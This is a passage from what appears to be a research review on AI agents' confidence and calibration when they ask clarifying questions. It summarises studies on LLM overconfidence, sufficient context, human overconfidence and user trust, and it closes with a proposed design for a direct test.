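An agent may also trust its own assumptions too much. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), six open models rated their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions. Their confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the rating method, when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared to come from a user. Presenting answers as the user's also improved calibration. But the models rated all four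 options for each question, including the three wrong ones, so anything that lowered their confidence would tend to improve calibration.

### Partial information

A true answer can cause overconfidence if it fills only one of several gaps. In the earlier example of a request with two gaps, one answer raises the chance of success from 0.225 to 0.45, and a second raises it to 0.9. An agent that treats the first answer as all it needs will forecast 0.9 when its true chance is 0.45.

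Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied a similar problem in question answering. They call context sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. They gave models documents related to each question and counted how often the models declined to answer.

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
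| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this change was an improvement, because the documents let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The researchers suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. The models tested date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

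The larger models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the documents were insufficient, because they remembered the missing fact, inferred it or guessed. An agent that forecast certain failure whenever it lacked information would therefore be too pessimistic.

Joren and colleagues also had a separate model rate whether the context was sufficient, then combined that rating with the answering model's confidence to decide which questions to answer. On the HotpotQA dataset, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B's answers by more than 10% at some settings, compared with using confidence alone. This is evidence of better discrimination, because the combined score helped to select questions the model would get right. On another dataset, Musique, adding the sufficiency rating did not improve on confidence alone for the same model.

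### How people respond to more information

People also tend to gain more confidence than accuracy as they learn more. In Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965), psychologists and students read a man's life story in four parts and answered the same multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes after each part. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

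*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports the same pattern in three further studies. It suggests that people don't account for their limited ability to use extra information. In terms of the four premises, people revise their confidence as if they had made full use of what they learned.

By contrast, thousands of forecasters in a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament became more accurate as information came in, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. The organisers had designed the questions and teamwork to improve forecasts, so conditions were more favourable than in Oskamp's study.

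Thinking about missing information can have the opposite effect from receiving more information. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and estimate the chance that they were right. Some first had to list two facts they didn't know that would have helped. For a question about which car had the largest engine, one such fact might be whether a particular model was an SUV.

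| Experiment | Overconfidence without the exercise | Overconfidence after listing unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Second study, four options per question | 23.5 points | 15.5 points |
| Third study, two options per question | 5.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Third study, topics with initial overconfidence | 15.3 points | 6.8 points |
| Third study, other topics | −2.6 points | −3.9 points |

The reductions in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the small change in the last row is not. This suggests that the exercise corrected misplaced confidence rather than making people less confident about everything. However, the difference between the two kinds of topic was only marginally significant (p = 0.063).

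Listing unknowns didn't significantly change how many questions people got right. They never learned the missing facts, so they had no new information to answer with. An agent does something similar in a provisional forecast when it notices that "active" is ambiguous and lowers its forecast from 0.9 to 0.54 before asking anything.

Walters and colleagues point out that the exercise can't help people with unknowns they wouldn't recognise as relevant even when prompted. For example, someone who doesn't know that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium won't list that as a missing fact. An agent has the same difficulty with the many gaps in HiL-Bench that become visible only after it starts work.

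### Users' confidence after clarifying questions

Questions can also make the user more confident in the result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before receiving each recommendation, while the others received it without being asked anything.

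Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one met a person's wish to install a lock themselves, but the lock would arrive in two weeks, after the one-week deadline. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in using each recommendation unchanged, and said whether they would use it that way.

| Measure | No questions | After questions | Statistically significant? |
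|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, all recommendations | 61.1 | 68.1 | Yes (p = 0.032) |
| Confidence, correct recommendations | 69.8 | 78.1 | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| Confidence, faulty recommendations | 56.8 | 63.1 | No (p = 0.12) |
| Accepted unchanged, correct | 61% | 76% | Yes (p = 0.039) |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty | 39% | 52% | Yes (p = 0.034) |
| Reported noticing the fault | 50% | 40% | No (p = 0.075) |

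The higher confidence in faulty recommendations could therefore be due to chance, but people did accept more of them. They also spent less time reviewing recommendations after answering questions, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly, so the effect seems specific to the individual recommendation.

People still distinguished correct recommendations from faulty ones about as well as before. Average confidence in the two kinds differed by 13 points without questions and 15 points with them. The questions mainly made people more willing to accept both kinds.

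This effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those topics, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere (p = 0.019). They may have thought a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or those parts of the recommendation may have fitted their preferences better. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

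Users may therefore check an agent's work less carefully when it asks questions, which makes an overconfident forecast more harmful. The participants in this experiment saw no forecast, so it is unclear whether an accurate one would have made them check faulty recommendations more carefully.

### Better calibration without better forecasting

Asking can improve calibration even if the agent ignores the answer when it makes its forecast. Suppose an agent forecasts 0.9 for every task. On 100 requests like the one about active customers, it succeeds 54 times without asking, so its calibration error is 0.36. It then learns to ask what "active" means and succeeds 90 times. Its calibration error drops to zero and its Brier score improves from 0.378 to 0.090 because its success rate now matches its unchanged forecast.

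This could easily happen in practice. In LHAW, asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's completion rate on outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks from 14% to 70%. An agent with those success rates that always forecast 0.7 would appear to go from very poor to perfect calibration.

AUROC would reveal that a constant forecast doesn't distinguish successes from failures. But AUROC alone can't establish whether asking makes forecasts more accurate, because asking can lower the AUROC of even a perfectly calibrated agent, as the earlier calculations showed.

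An irrelevant reply can serve as a placebo and help separate the explanations. The one used here gives only the day the managers will read the customer report. The table compares three agents on that report. One revises its forecast correctly, one always forecasts 0.9, and one forecasts 0.9 after any reply.

| Reply | True chance of success | Correct reviser | Always says 0.9 | Says 0.9 after any reply |
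|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| The definition of "active" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| An irrelevant fact | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

All three agents are perfectly calibrated after they learn the definition, so a test using only those cases couldn't distinguish them. Comparing forecasts with and without the definition identifies the agent that always forecasts 0.9, and the irrelevant reply identifies the one that becomes more confident after any exchange.

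Researchers can also measure how much an answer helps the forecast itself. The agent asks its question and, before reading the reply, estimates its chance of succeeding once it has the answer. It then reads the reply and estimates again. Both forecasts are about the same attempt, so any difference in their Brier scores comes from the forecasts and not from the agent's work on the task.

In the customer report, a well-calibrated agent would forecast 0.9 both times, because it expects to do equally well whichever interpretation the user wants. The user's answer helps the agent do the task but doesn't improve the forecast here. It would do so only if different answers implied different chances of success, as in the earlier variant where the agent can access only purchase records.

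### Direct tests

A direct test would train an agent to ask for missing context, let it choose its questions on whole tasks, and compare the accuracy of its success forecasts before and after the answers. No published experiment appears to do all of this.

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) is one of the closest studies. A model sees three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one, such as "Bottom left is bright pink", and has to pick the right grid. The researchers told the models to ask a question if they were uncertain. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked questions on 24% of the items, and one of the researchers replied to all 116 questions. Only 42% of them were relevant to the task. When a question was irrelevant, the researcher described the grid more clearly instead of answering.

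The researchers then had the model choose again. They measured its confidence by having it answer five times and taking the share of answers that agreed.

| Difficulty | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 70.3% | 78.4% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Medium | 75.7% | 64.9% | 88.6% | 87.6% |
| Easy | 85.7% | 78.6% | 86.7% | 96.2% |
| All 116 items | 77.6% | 74.1% | 87.1% | 90.2% |

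The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 16. Confidence stayed the same on the hard items, where accuracy rose, and increased on the easy ones, where accuracy fell. Overall accuracy fell by only four items, which could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the answers, which were true and meant to help, improved the model's estimates.

GPT-5-mini was better at deciding when to ask. Without asking questions, it got 91% of all items right but only 71% of the ones it later asked about, so its questions were a useful sign of difficulty. Ali and colleagues didn't test how getting answers affected its confidence.

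Neither model had learned to ask by training on this task, and each chose among three pictures. Other studies cover different parts of a direct test.

| Study | Source of the questions | Trained to ask? | What the model forecasts | Compared before and after answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Prepared conversations | No | Whether its guess is right | Yes |
| Ali and colleagues | The model | No | Whether its guess is right | Yes |
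| *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* | A separate model | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Hathidara | None | No | Whether the attempt will succeed | No |

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also comes close to testing this. Its agents can ask for clarification and report their confidence at every step, and half of the tasks in its clarification tests are incomplete. On the household clarification test, the method improved a combined measure of precision and recall for asking by 73% over a simpler prompt, averaged over five models. However, the study scores asking by whether the request was incomplete and treats predicting failure as a separate objective, so a good score for asking doesn't show that the answers improved the forecasts. The system in *Ask or Assume* doesn't forecast success.

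Researchers could combine these parts into a direct test. They could train one group of agents to ask questions and another only to complete tasks, then give both groups complete and incomplete requests. Each agent would forecast its success before asking, after asking but before reading the reply, and after reading it. Some replies would contain the missing fact, and others only an irrelevant one. To score the provisional forecasts, agents would again have to attempt some tasks without asking questions.

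Such a test would need to be fairly large. With the 100 tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, one model's AUROC was uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction, roughly as large as the improvement from Hathidara's training.
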